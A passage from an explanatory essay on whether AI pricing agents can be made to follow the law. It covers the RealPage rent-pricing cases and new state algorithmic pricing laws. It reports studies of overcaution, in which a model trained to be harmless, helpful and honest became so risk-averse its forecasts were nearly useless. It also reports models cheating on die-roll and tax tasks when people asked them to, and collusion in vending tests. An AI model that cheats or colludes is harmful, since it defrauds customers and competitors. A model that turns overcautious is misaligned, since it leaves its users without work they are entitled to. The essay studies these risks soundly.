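If millions of agents follow the courts exactly, one mistaken ruling could also change what all of them do at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear disputes about the law these agents must follow.

The objection most relevant to profit is that training an agent to behave well may make it too cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to be harmless, helpful, honest or all three. The version trained to be all three described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers. It also put less money into risky investments, and telling it to like risk didn't easily reverse the change.

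The researchers then used the models to forecast companies' investment from what managers said in calls with investors. The original model scored 0.124 on average, the version trained to be harmless scored 0.050, and the version trained in all three qualities scored 0.001, which made its forecasts nearly useless. Training in one of the other two qualities alone, however, improved the forecasts. The study used a small model that is now old, and it trained general good behaviour rather than obedience to the law. Its results show that such training can make a model more cautious about lawful choices too, but they don't measure how much profit a current law-following agent would lose.

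### What instructions and training achieve

The simplest way to exclude an option is to tell the agent not to choose it. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings on models that people had asked to cheat. They told the models either that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, or that misreporting was forbidden under any circumstances. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

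Any of the warnings usually stopped GPT-4 from cheating. In the die study, the three newer models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. The ban in that position also worked best for tax. A company that wants one general instruction to cover everything would instead have to predict each offence and write a ban for it. But searching widely for profit is useful because it finds options nobody predicted, and some of those will be offences nobody thought to ban.

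In the die game, an honest agent earned 35 cents instead of 60. The cost of honesty in a real business depends on whether a lawful plan earns nearly as much as an unlawful one. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude in the vending tests, which suggests that a developer can quickly release a better-behaved model. But comparing Opus 5.5 with other models doesn't show how much profit it gave up by refusing.

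### Who answers for an agent's offence

American employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, a rule called respondeat superior. Some scholars want to apply it to the owners of AI agents. But the rule applies only when the employee broke a legal duty, and current law gives programs no duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would fill this gap by giving agents legal duties but no rights. Even without such a change, owners can be liable for their own carelessness, for instance if they let an agent set prices and never check what it does.

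The best-known dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to apartment landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and, in January 2025, added six property managers that used its software. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) describes the case as one of the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

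According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases, renewals and vacancies, and RealPage's software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The software also had built-in rules that tended to push rents up. The alleged offence was the companies' agreement to share the data and use the software, so the government didn't need to show that the software intended anything.

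RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing under a settlement announced in November 2025 (Rico, 2025). It agreed that, with limited exceptions, its software would not use competitors' private data when recommending rents. Private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

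These terms bar RealPage from using certain inputs instead of charging it for using them. A monitor can check what data a program uses much more easily than a prosecutor can prove a secret understanding between landlords. But the simple pricing programs described earlier learned to keep prices high without any private data, so they would pass this check.

In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could carry on mostly as before. But landlords have paid more than RealPage's federal settlement might suggest. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that renters had sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators, and that a court has approved the settlements.

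We would need to know how much extra rent the landlords collected to tell whether the practice was profitable. Suppose that together they let a million apartments at $1,500 a month. Raising rents by 2% for one year would then have covered the $360 million.

Nine states are still pursuing the case against RealPage after a court refused to dismiss it in the autumn of 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). LivCor, one of the landlords, has agreed to pay $7 million and stop using competitors' private data to set rents.

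### New state laws on pricing software

Courts have disagreed about whether sharing a pricing algorithm is automatically illegal or must be judged by its effects, as Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California* explains. Several states have passed their own laws. New York's covers rent-setting tools, and the table gives three others described in Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

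| State | What the law bans | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring others to adopt its prices | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Setting rents or occupancy levels with software that processes competitors' private data | January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Certain kinds of coordination on rents, including through algorithms | July 2027 |

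Because state laws differ, a landlord's pricing agent could be breaking the law in one building but not in another across the state line. To exclude illegal options, the agent would need to know where each building is and when each law takes effect.

California's law on common pricing algorithms applies to every industry, and to sellers of the software as well as its users. But Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) argues that it may not ban anything that was previously legal, because a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion. The law could still raise the expected penalty. Together with a companion law, it makes cases easier to bring, adds civil penalties and raises the maximum criminal penalties, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025).

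The law defines a shared pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Two shops that hire the same general-purpose model to watch each other's prices might fit this definition. But unless the shops or their agents made some kind of agreement, a prosecutor would probably have no conspiracy to charge.

Other new laws deal with software that charges each customer a different price, as the insurer's software does in Beale and colleagues' example. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This should make it easier for customers to notice the practice and buy elsewhere.

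Since October 2026, Maryland has banned large food shops and delivery services from using a customer's personal data to charge that customer more for food, with some exceptions. The state can punish an offender only if it fails to fix the problem within 45 days of being notified, and the law doesn't let customers sue. A shop that overcharges people for a year and stops when the notice arrives can therefore keep the money.
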